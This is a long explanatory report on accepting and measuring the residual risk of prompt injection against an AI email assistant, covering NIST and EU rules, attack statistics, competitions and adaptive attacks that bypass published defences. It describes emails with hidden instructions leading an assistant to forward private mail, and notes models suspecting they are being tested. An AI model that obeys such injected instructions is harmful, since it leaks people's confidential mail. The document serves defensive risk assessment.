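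A person can accept a risk only if they know what it is and have the authority to accept it. If the head of the merger team signs a form that says "residual prompt injection risk: low", she has not accepted a 9% attack success rate, because the form does not mention it. The engineer who built the filter may understand the risk better than anyone, but he is a poor choice to accept it because he has an interest in calling his own work finished.

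The AI RMF gives little guidance on who should accept a residual risk. Govern 2.3 makes executive leadership responsible for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. For Manage 2.2, NIST suggests that organisations document their risk acceptance procedures but doesn't describe one. A workable procedure might let a department head accept the risk for a mailbox of newsletters and leave the decision on the merger team's mailboxes to an executive accountable for the whole company's losses.

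### A limit for safety and none for security

Measure 2.6, on safety, includes the condition that the remaining risk stays within the organisation's tolerance, whereas under Measure 2.7, on security, the organisation only evaluates and documents security and resilience.

The company could therefore record that adapted attacks succeed in 18 of 200 attempts, re-enable the sending function the same day, and still achieve Measure 2.7.

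NIST's subcategories for security, privacy, fairness, transparency and environmental impact stop at examining or evaluating something and documenting the result. Only two trustworthy characteristics have to be demonstrated before deployment: safety, and validity and reliability (Measure 2.5). The lack of a demonstration requirement matters more for security than for some of the others, because an attacker will look for the weakness that the company documented and left in place.

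Defenders of the framework can reply that other outcomes fill this gap. Map 1.5 calls for the organisation to determine and document its risk tolerances, and Govern 1.3 calls for processes that use its tolerance to decide how much risk management it needs. Manage 1.1 covers the decision on whether deployment should proceed, while Manage 1.2 and 1.3 cover ranking the risks and planning responses to the serious ones. An organisation that did all this in good faith would have both the 18 in 200 figure and its tolerance, and it would be strange to ignore the difference between them.

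This reply is right about organisations that act in good faith, but none of these outcomes requires the remaining security risk to be within the tolerance. An organisation can decide to proceed under Manage 1.1 for any reason, and it can accept the risk as its planned response under Manage 1.3. It may also choose only some of the subcategories, and if it skipped Map 1.5, it would have no tolerance to compare the risk with.

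The limit in NIST's Measure 2.6 can be read as covering all the system's remaining risk, including the risk of leaked mail, because it applies to "its residual negative risk" without specifying safety risk. However, the rest of the subcategory is about safety risks and safety metrics, so a company could reasonably read the limit as covering only safety risk.

Either way, the usefulness of the limit in Measure 2.6 depends on how residual risk is defined. A company that uses Manage 1.4's definition, and counts a risk as "unmitigated" only if nothing has been done to reduce it, can mitigate every risk slightly, report a residual risk of zero, and conclude that it is within any tolerance. A company can avoid both problems with a sentence in its policy: no AI system goes into use while its remaining security risk exceeds the documented tolerance, unless a named executive accepts the exception.

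### Who decides under US federal rules

A company that uses the AI RMF sets its own risk tolerance and then decides whether it has met that tolerance, but US federal agencies have less freedom.

Under NIST's older Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, a senior official called the authorising official decides whether an information system may operate. By authorising the system, this official accepts the remaining security and privacy risk on the agency's behalf. If an agency ran the email assistant and the merger agreement leaked, a signed authorisation would show who had accepted the risk. This does not guarantee a wise decision, but it makes it difficult for a system to go into operation without anyone having decided to accept its risk, as happened with the website chatbot.

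Under a second set of rules, OMB, the White House budget office, directs agencies to apply minimum risk management practices to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could have significant impacts when deployed. According to ExecutiveGov's *OPM Urges Federal Agencies to Advance AI Use in Hiring*, a use is high-impact when the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with legal or other significant consequences, such as affecting someone's chances of getting a job. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment and monitoring for adverse effects.

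An agency that doesn't want to apply a practice can ask its chief AI officer for a waiver. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order* lists the grounds, which include that the practice would increase overall risk or impede critical operations, and mentions annual certification and possible revocation. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies must also track their waivers, report them to OMB and disclose them publicly. The officer who grants a waiver therefore knows that outsiders will see it, a pressure the AI RMF lacks. A waiver differs from accepting a measured risk, because an agency that waives testing may never learn how large the risk is.

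Agencies decide whether a use is high-impact. In August 2026, the government's personnel office (OPM) advised that several hiring uses, including résumé screening, generally are not, provided an official independently reviews the underlying record and adopts the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* quotes OPM's chief information officer, who thought agencies had been too cautious. It also quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who welcomed the clearer instructions but worried that a tool can strongly influence an outcome without an agency considering it high-impact. That worry seems justified for résumé screening, since an official with 600 applications may review only those the tool ranked highest.

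An agency's email assistant that leaks mail would probably fall outside these rules, because its output is not a principal basis for a decision about anyone. The authorising official would still have to deal with the leak.

### Who decides under the EU AI Act

European law comes closest to setting a legal limit on residual risk. For high-risk AI systems, Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires that the residual risk associated with each hazard and the overall residual risk of the system both be "judged to be acceptable".

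Because both are judged, a provider cannot excuse one severe hazard by pointing to a good average, or forty small hazards by pointing out that each is small. The article also does not use the word "sum", so the overall judgment can account for shared causes and for findings that make each other worse. Under paragraph 8, providers must test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. The company's limit of 4 in 200 would be such a threshold.

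Article 9 of the EU AI Act does not specify who decides whether residual risk is acceptable. According to VDE, a German electrical engineering association, the provider assesses the overall residual risk after taking all its measures, and may not place the system on the market if that risk is unacceptable. The company that wants to sell the system therefore makes the first judgment, as under the AI RMF. Under the Act, however, a wrong judgment breaks the law, and a public authority can challenge it.

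Paragraph 3 may leave a gap because it confines the article to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information. Read literally, it exempts a risk that no reasonable design could reduce from the acceptability test, although such a risk might need the test most. For prompt injection, whether the test applies can depend on how the risk is described. The provider could argue that nobody can design away the risk that "the model may follow a forged instruction", but the test applies if the risk is that "the assistant may send private mail to a stranger", because the provider can remove the sending function.

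The article does not bind anyone yet. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026, but an amending law moved that date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. AI in products such as medical devices and machinery has until 2 August 2028. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), late technical standards and the slow creation of national bodies made compliance more burdensome than expected. An ordinary office email assistant is unlikely to be high-risk unless it also does something like sorting job applications.

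| Rules | Who accepts the risk | Limit on the remaining risk | Check from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | The organisation's leaders | Its own tolerance, explicitly only for safety | None |
| SP 800-37 | The authorising official | What that official finds acceptable | Oversight within government |
| OMB rules on high-impact AI | The chief AI officer, for waivers of a practice | Minimum practices | Reports to OMB and public disclosure of waivers |
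| EU AI Act, Article 9 | The provider | Each risk and the overall risk acceptable | Public authorities, from December 2027 at the earliest |

### How much reduction is enough

A rule that the remaining risk must be acceptable leaves open how much an organisation must do to reduce the risk first. The Commission's draft of the EU AI Act would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible", regardless of cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino, writing while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, call this unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard.

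Their evidence comes from medical devices, where the Commission had insisted on the same phrase. The bodies that certify devices complained that they no longer knew where manufacturers should stop reducing risk. One trade publication advised manufacturers to keep any analysis of economic impact in a separate document. Cost still influenced decisions under the strict rule, but it no longer appeared in the file that the certifier read, which makes it harder to find out later why a company accepted a risk.

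Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred a standard of reasonableness that weighs the likelihood and severity of harm against a precaution's cost and the usefulness it takes away. They also suggested a test from British safety law, "as low as reasonably practicable", under which an organisation may refuse a safeguard only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose switching off outside mail for the merger team costs $50,000 a year in lost time and prevents an expected loss of $30,000. A simple cost-benefit comparison favours leaving outside mail on. Under the British test, the company would probably have to switch it off, because a cost less than twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

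The final Article 9 of the EU AI Act adopts the European Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible". The phrase sounds nearly as strict as the Commission's draft, but the article softens it with the word "reasonably" in paragraph 3 and a reference to "appropriate balance" in paragraph 4. In the AI RMF, NIST says only that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive. A company using the framework could adopt the British test as its own policy, and probably should for risks that fall mainly on other people.

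### Risks that other people bear

The company decides whether to accept the 18 in 200, but much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. A job applicant's medical history may be in the mailbox because she explained a gap in her CV. She did not choose the assistant, gets nothing from it and probably does not know it exists. NIST partly acknowledges this problem when it writes that residual risk directly affects end users and other individuals and communities. Yet it defines risk tolerance as the readiness of the organisation, or another party that builds or runs the AI, to bear risk.

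Fraser and Bello y Villarino develop this objection for the EU. They argue that how much risk to people's rights is acceptable is a question of values, which technical skill does not settle. Commercial providers also have an interest in resolving doubtful cases in favour of lower costs. Technical standards don't help much, because the people who write them are mostly technology insiders with little experience of human rights. They propose involving affected groups and having regulators with political legitimacy make or guide these judgments. NIST was aware of the argument, since the Playbook lists an earlier, 2021 version of their work as further reading for Manage 1.4. The Parliament's amendments would have involved experts and outside stakeholders "when relevant" in reducing the risks, but Article 9(5) as adopted does not include that phrase.

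Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, go further for the most powerful AI systems. They want regulators to set the acceptable level for each category of risk and developers to prove that they are below it. Their model is nuclear power, where a reactor design must be shown to have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. As an illustration, they suggest a threshold of 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons causing a major global security risk, but they give no time period, so it is unclear whether the figure applies per year or per system. This division of labour makes sense when a mistake could kill thousands of people outside the organisation, but regulators could not set a figure for every office tool, and few people would want them to.

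It is sometimes acceptable to impose a risk on people without their consent. Drivers put pedestrians at risk every day, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino point out that society does not respond by making everyone drive at 5 km per hour. The company cannot ask everyone who has ever emailed it for consent, and if it had to, a single refusal would stop the project. The objection to imposing a risk without consent is strongest where those at risk get no benefit, cannot avoid the risk and have nobody to speak for them. All of that is true of the job applicant, but much less so of the other party to the merger, which can have its lawyers ask how the company handles confidential mail and can withdraw if it dislikes the answer.

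The AI RMF provides for outside input. Under Measure 3.3, organisations set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and appeal outcomes, although an applicant cannot report a leak she doesn't know about. Under Measure 1.3, they consult affected communities in support of assessments "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". This condition is circular, because an organisation with a high tolerance for other people's losses would see little need to consult the people with most reason to object to it.

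For the assistant, the company could first sort mail by whether its owners have a say in accepting the risk. It might accept the remaining risk for internal scheduling, ask the merger partner about the deal documents, and keep the assistant out of the recruitment mailbox until the adapted attacks fail far more often.

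## Measuring the risk left after a fix

Before anyone lets the email assistant send mail again, they need to know how much the fix reduced the attack and how often it still works. Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, gives a simple formula for the reduction:

mitigation effectiveness = 1 − (attack success rate after the fix / attack success rate before the fix)

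A result of 1 means the fix stopped every attack in the test, 0 means it changed nothing, and a negative result means it helped the attacker. With the original messages, successful attacks fell from 46 in 200 to 3 in 200, so the fix was about 93% effective (1 − 3/46). The adapted messages succeeded 18 times, which gives about 61% when compared with the same 46 (1 − 18/46).

The 61% is a poor comparison because both the assistant and the testers' messages changed. Suppose the testers had put the same effort into attacking the unprotected assistant and had succeeded 120 times in 200. The fix would then be 85% effective against determined testers (1 − 18/120). The adapted messages may also work badly on the unprotected assistant, since wording that gets past a filter may be less effective on the model. If they succeeded there only 30 times in 200, the fix would be 40% effective against those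 particular messages. The company can measure this by sending the adapted messages to a test copy without the fix.

The percentage also leaves out the starting rate. A fix that cuts the rate from 90% to 9% and one that cuts it from 1% to 0.1% are both 90% effective, so a record should include the rates before and after the fix.

### Fixes that make things worse

Aydin measured the effectiveness of a defence based on the "Think First, Verify Always" protocol in 12,180 trials on seven AI models. Each model worked normally, then under attack, and then under attack with the defence. The attacks covered seven kinds of manipulation, most of them broader than prompt injection. The table gives the median across models.

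| Manipulation | Attack success without the defence | Mitigation effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to adopt an improper role | 22% | 1.00 |
| Burying important content in irrelevant material | 93% | 0.67 |
| Biasing the model gradually | 87% | 0.08 |
| Emotional or slanted framing | 94% | 0.02 |
| Prompting invented citations | 93% | 0.00 |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 67% | 0.00 |
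| Planting false claims in the context | 56% | −0.32 |

Planting false claims is probably the closest to the attack on the email assistant, because both work through material that the model reads. Telling models to verify the claims had no effect at best, and on one model it raised the error rate by 135%. An increase of that size would turn the 46 successful attacks on the assistant into 108. Against slanted framing, the defence had a median reduction of almost zero but achieved 96% on one model. When the supplier replaces the model behind the assistant, the company therefore has to check whether the fix still helps, as well as whether the attack still works.

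Aydin also calculates a residual risk score by multiplying an "inherent risk" score from 0 to 10 by one minus the mitigation effectiveness. This score is less useful than the formula because inherent risk is scaled so that the lowest of the seven manipulations always gets 0. Here the improper role gets 0 even though 22% of those attacks succeeded, which is almost the assistant's original rate. Every manipulation also has the same impact value, so the score doesn't reflect how much harm would follow.

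### What 3 successes in 200 can establish

The 200 attempts are a sample, so another 200 would probably give a slightly different count. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with the result.

| Test | Successes in 200 | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix, original messages | 46 | 23% | 17% to 29% |
| After the fix, original messages | 3 | 1.5% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
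| After the fix, adapted messages | 18 | 9% | 5% to 14% |

The mitigation effectiveness is uncertain too. The 93% could plausibly be anything from 79% to 98%, and the 61% anything from 35% to 76%.

The company had set a limit of 4 successes in 200 for closing the finding. Three successes are within that limit, but the true rate could still be above 2%, since the interval reaches 4.3%. An assistant with a true rate of 4% would pass this test about one time in ten.

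Zero successes in 200 attempts would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5%, because at that rate all 200 attempts would fail about 5% of the time (0.985²⁰⁰). Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this upper bound. To support the 0.1% limit derived earlier for the merger team, the company would need about 3,000 attempts without a success.

These calculations assume that every attempt is separate evidence. If the testers sent ten messages twenty times each, and each message either always works or never does, the 200 attempts would amount to only ten observations. Even if all ten messages failed, as many as 26% of similar messages might still work. Testing 200 different messages would be much more informative. Executive Gov reports that NIST has highlighted generalized linear mixed models, a family of statistical models that can quantify uncertainty in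 AI test results more precisely when evaluators specify them correctly. For the assistant, such a model could separate differences between messages from random variation between attempts.

The count of successful attacks also depends on how success is judged. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, whereas fixed rules counted 15.4%. The company can avoid most of this disagreement by checking the mail server's log, which shows whether the private message was sent.

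### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails once can send another email. If each attempt has a 1.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰, or about 78%. Replacing 1.5% with the lower and upper ends of its confidence interval gives 26% and 99%.

Independence means that the result of one attempt doesn't change the chances of the next. If the attacker learns from each reply, the attempts aren't independent and 78% is too low. They also aren't independent if the attacker keeps sending a message that the assistant will never obey, and then the next 99 copies add almost nothing to the chance of success.

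Two tests show how far the formula can be from real results. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried five malicious tasks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports on the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of strong attacks.

| Test | Success on one attempt | Success after repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
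|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Almost 100% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Gray Swan, Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |

The formula is close for ten attempts and badly wrong for 100. A likely reason is that it uses an average success rate, which hides large differences between tasks. Some attacks work almost every time and others almost never, and repeating those that almost never work doesn't help much. It is better to measure the success rate over repeated attempts directly than to calculate it from a single rate.

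### Published defences under adaptive attack

The gap between 3 and 18 successes for the email assistant is invented, but real defences have shown much larger gaps. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their automated attacks to each defence, used plenty of computing power, and ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

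| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors screen the text | Above 90% |
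| PIGuard | A separate detector screens the text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

A fixed set of known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. A company that tested only with those attacks would have concluded that it had nearly solved the problem.

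The 95% is the automated attacks' success rate after many rounds of trial and adjustment, not the chance that any one email succeeds. When the defence was a detector, the attacks also received its confidence score after each try. Someone emailing a company from outside gets far less feedback. Still, the result shows that a persistent, well-equipped attacker can usually get past these defences. On a selected subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

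The assistant's filter is the same kind of defence as the detectors, so the company should expect skilled attackers to get past it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks. All 12 defences try either to recognise an attack or to make the model resist it, and none restricts what the system can do afterwards. The results are therefore not evidence against a mail server rule that blocks unapproved mail.

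CAISI found a similar gap with an AI agent running on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest known attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model, and the best worked 81% of the time. They measured success on tasks they hadn't used to develop the attacks, so the 81% isn't just the result of fitting attacks to particular tasks. The attacks also worked in three other simulated settings. The model is old, so the 81% is a poor guide to current products, but the jump from 11% is still a good argument for adaptive testing.

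A defence can also do little against attacks that are merely different from those it was designed to stop. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested Spotlighting against attacks that tamper with the user's task. With Spotlighting, the attacks' success rate fell from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 20.6% to 18.6% on Sonnet 4 and from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1. It rose from 17.4% to 17.5% on Kimi K2.5, too small a change to conclude that Spotlighting made the model more vulnerable. By Aydin's formula, Spotlighting was at best 27% effective.

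### Public competitions

Large competitions give a better idea of what many different attackers can find. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held that year, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. For breaches of confidentiality, indirect attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for direct attacks. When the organisers reran a selection of the attacks, a single query produced between 20% and 60% of the forbidden behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries produced nearly 100% for most models.

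A later competition focused on indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, including one in which a planted email interferes with an assistant sorting a mailbox. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

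These rates depend heavily on what counts as an attempt and a success. Participants could try an attack several times before submitting it for judging, and the organisers divided successes by all tries. Dividing the 8,648 successes by the 67,634 submissions would give an overall rate of 12.8% rather than 3.2%. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if it also hid the harmful action from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those met the other conditions. For the email assistant, the company should count all leaks, whether or not the employee notices them.

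Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers rarely know that much, but they may be able to continue over several messages, which the competition didn't allow. The researchers warn against reading the rates as measures of security in actual use.

The competition also produced more evidence against treating attempts as independent. When the researchers reran attacks that had already succeeded, those against Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. An attacker who finds a message that works against Claude Opus 4.5 therefore has a much higher chance than 0.5% of succeeding with it again.

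Successful attacks also transfer unevenly between models. Attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, but none that worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same pattern. The organisers published 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed against every closed model. A company that used only those to test an assistant running on a closed model would probably record zero successes and learn almost nothing.

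### Where current models stand

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says Gray Swan has held the indirect injection competition repeatedly during 2026. The best models have become much harder to fool. Schneier (2026) quotes figures for a related benchmark in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Attackers beat Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 3.1% and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on the external benchmark.

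If these figures carried over to the email assistant, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with Opus 5 would reduce successful attacks within 15 attempts by 90%, more than many added defences achieve. They may not carry over, because resistance depends on where the attack arrives. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates when attackers address the model directly and higher ones when the attack comes through tools and outside content, as it does in a mailbox. A result of zero should also be reported with its sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%.

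*What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public experiment that closely resembles the email assistant. Irarrázaval invited strangers to email his AI assistant and try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against obeying emails. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people sent 6,000 messages and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent and typical of real attacks, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%.

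That is encouraging, but the attempts were not independent and may not have been typical. Irarrázaval thinks that a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone sending 20 variations at once. The same model, Opus 4.6, was also much weaker when it operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time in that setting, and that 200 attempts raised this to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Willison still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, and leaking a merger agreement would be irreversible.

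### The proof NIST announced in June 2026

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev adapted the proof from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules cannot prove every true statement. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the argument, which appeared in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

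The proof assumes that an organisation has a policy on which prompts to block, and that everything enforcing this policy is a computation. It represents the guardrails as a "checker", which accepts a statement only if the statement is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify. The main version also assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. The argument then runs as follows:

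1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a large number n, and consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt.
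4. This program has to contain the number n, which takes only about log₂ n bits, and some fixed code. If n is large enough, the program is shorter than n. But it outputs a prompt that, according to the verified statement, no program that short can output.

This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and gives a second version of the proof for systems that limit prompt length.

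The conclusion goes further than the steps support. The statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful, and a filter can block a prompt without verifying either. The theorem would apply even to a filter that stopped every hidden instruction by blocking all incoming mail. To show that a useful filter must let some attacks through, the proof would need a further assumption about the ordinary messages the filter has to allow.

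The version of the argument for limited prompts has another gap because it works only if prompts can be longer than the checker's code, which the search program includes. A detector with hundreds of megabytes of parameters is larger than the prompts most models accept.

Vassilev also argues, less formally, that attackers can disguise a request in practically unlimited ways because language is so ambiguous. This argument is persuasive, and the tests by Nasr and colleagues support it. Schneier also takes it as known that nobody can prevent prompt injection in general, but observes that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases.

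The proof doesn't give a success rate for attacks on a particular system. It is consistent with adapted attacks on the email assistant continuing to succeed 9% of the time, but also with better engineering reducing that to 0.01%. Vassilev points out that it also doesn't show how to find an attack. Restricting the assistant's powers can still help, because no wording can make the assistant send mail through a server that refuses to accept it.

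Based on the work, NIST recommends continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails when one is found, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The evidence from adaptive testing would justify this advice even without the proof.

### NIST's draft evaluation method

NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2) describes a procedure the company could use to design evaluations for Measure 2.7. "TEVV" stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. NIST published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 6 October.

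The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists. This table applies them to the assistant:

| Stage | For the email assistant |
|---|---|
| Articulate and organize | Ask whether an outsider can obtain merger documents through the assistant now that it has the fix |
| Define and construct | Choose the original messages, newly adapted messages, and a trial of the confirmation step with busy employees |
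| Apply and measure | Run the tests and record attempts, successes and what the employees approved |
| Synthesize and interrogate | Decide what the results show about the merger team's mailboxes, and what nobody tested |

Starting from the question exposes a gap in the company's tests. If the testers themselves approved or rejected each outgoing message, the 18 successes might not reflect what happens when an employee approves 60 messages a day. But the draft doesn't set standard tests that every system must pass, so the company still has to justify its own limit on successes.

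Marks also highlights the draft's warning about Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure can stop being a good one once it becomes a target. Engineers who can run the same 200 messages every night may end up with a filter that recognises those messages and little else. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, list unlimited test runs among 57 ways a benchmark can mislead people who rely on it for decisions. They examined 26 popular benchmarks and found significant risks in all of them. The company can keep its nightly script for spotting sudden changes, but it should reserve some messages that the engineers never see for the retest that decides whether to close the finding.

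CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a narrower draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks for language models and agents. The draft would suit the nightly script better than it would suit the adaptive tests, which need people.

### From a success rate to a risk

To estimate risk from the attack success rate, the company also has to estimate how often people will attack, how much effort an attack takes and how much harm a successful attack would do.

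Exposure depends on the kind of attacks as well as their number. Suppose 100 malicious messages arrive in a year and the attempts are independent. If ten of the messages are designed to get around the fix, the chance of at least one leak rises from 78% to 90%.

The more effort an attack takes, the fewer attackers will try it. If the testers needed three weeks to adapt their messages, few attackers would do the same to read newsletters, though some might to read a merger agreement. If the testers needed an afternoon, the company should expect adapted attacks on almost any mailbox. The testers' hours are therefore worth recording beside the 18 successes. But attackers can share what they find, so once one has adapted the messages, others may not need to repeat the work. *AgentCanary* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, similarly attributes the threat of indirect injection more to its persistence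 and low cost at scale than to the success of a single attempt.

The 57% average in CAISI's experiment covers five tasks with very different consequences. One is to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another is to steal a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. A low success rate on the ransom task could matter more than a high one on the email task.

The following figures are invented, like the rest of the example. They are based on the assumptions that attempts are independent and that only the first leak from each mailbox causes a loss.

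| | Newsletter mailbox | Merger team's mailbox |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in a year | 100 with original messages | 10 with adapted messages |
| Success rate per attempt | 1.5% | 9% |
| Chance of at least one leak | 78% | 61% |
| Cost of a leak to the company | $100 | $400,000 |
| Expected loss | $78 | $244,000 |

The newsletter mailbox is more likely to leak, so a list sorted by the chance of a leak would rank it above the merger team's mailbox, which carries by far the greater risk.

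More testing would make the $244,000 estimate only somewhat more precise. The confidence interval for the adapted attacks' success rate, 5% to 14%, gives an expected loss of roughly $160,000 to $310,000. The guess of ten attempts matters more. Two attempts would give an expected loss of about $69,000, and fifty would give about $396,000. The company could improve that guess by counting the hidden instructions its filter catches each month. The count would miss messages that get past the filter, so the true number of attempts could only be higher.

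## What a residual-risk statement says

The company now has attack success rates for the email assistant and rough estimates of what a leak would cost. Whoever decides whether to turn the sending function back on will need a clear written record of both. Manage 1.4 covers documenting the residual risks faced by end users and by organisations that buy the system or build on it.

In the Playbook, NIST suggests that an organisation record these risks and have a procedure for disclosing them to deployers. It also suggests telling deployers what safe operation requires, what the known limitations are and which warning labels to use. NIST adds questions that an organisation can answer in its records, such as who will re-verify the system once it is in use, who will communicate updates and how often, and how current the information available to outsiders is. The suggestions don't specify a format,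 so an organisation could follow them in one paragraph or forty pages.

### Ten parts and the reasons for them

A usable statement starts with a scenario that identifies the attacker, the route, and what the attacker gains. The head of the merger team would not know from the words "prompt injection" alone that the attacker only has to send an email, or that private mail would be exposed.

The statement next describes what the company fixed, because the results hold only while the fix is running. If the statement leaves out the confirmation step, an administrator who gets complaints about that step may switch it off without realising that the accepted risk depended on it.

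The statement should report the test conditions along with the evidence: the date, the model release, the number of attempts and successes, who wrote the attacks, how much time they had, and how much they knew about the fix. It should also describe how realistic the test was, since models increasingly notice when they are being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicions of a test more frequently than other recent Claude models. According to Anthropic, it is therefore harder to predict how the two will behave in real use. Testers who filled a dummy mailbox with obviously fake mail should therefore mention it.

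A residual-risk statement should list the attacks that nobody tried as well as those that still succeed. If nobody tried attacks through calendar invitations and the statement doesn't mention them, a reader may assume that calendar invitations are safe. The statement should also identify who bears the remaining risk, so that the approver knows whether she is accepting it for her own department or for other people.

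Assumptions are untested claims that the conclusion depends on, such as the claim that employees read the messages they approve. Monitoring is how the company would find out that an assumption is wrong.

The statement needs an owner, who keeps the safeguards running and the text up to date, and an approver, who has accepted the risk. They should be different people so that the owner doesn't approve their own work.

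The last two parts are an expiry date and a list of events that reopen the statement. The list covers sudden changes, such as a new model, and the expiry date covers gradual ones, such as a mailbox filling with more sensitive mail. Models can change more often than most companies schedule reviews. Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing how they tested its abilities and safety. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated 3 September, its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) 7 October, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 17 November. A company with a yearly review could have fallen two releases behind in those eleven weeks.

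### The statement for the email assistant

Suppose the company wants to try the sending function in one place before deciding about the rest. It picks the facilities team's shared mailbox, which handles room bookings, deliveries and repairs. All the details in this statement are invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Facilities team's shared mailbox, from 27 November 2026. Outside mail stays off for all other mailboxes |
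| Scenario | An outsider sends an email with hidden instructions, and the assistant forwards private mail to the outsider. The attacker needs no password |
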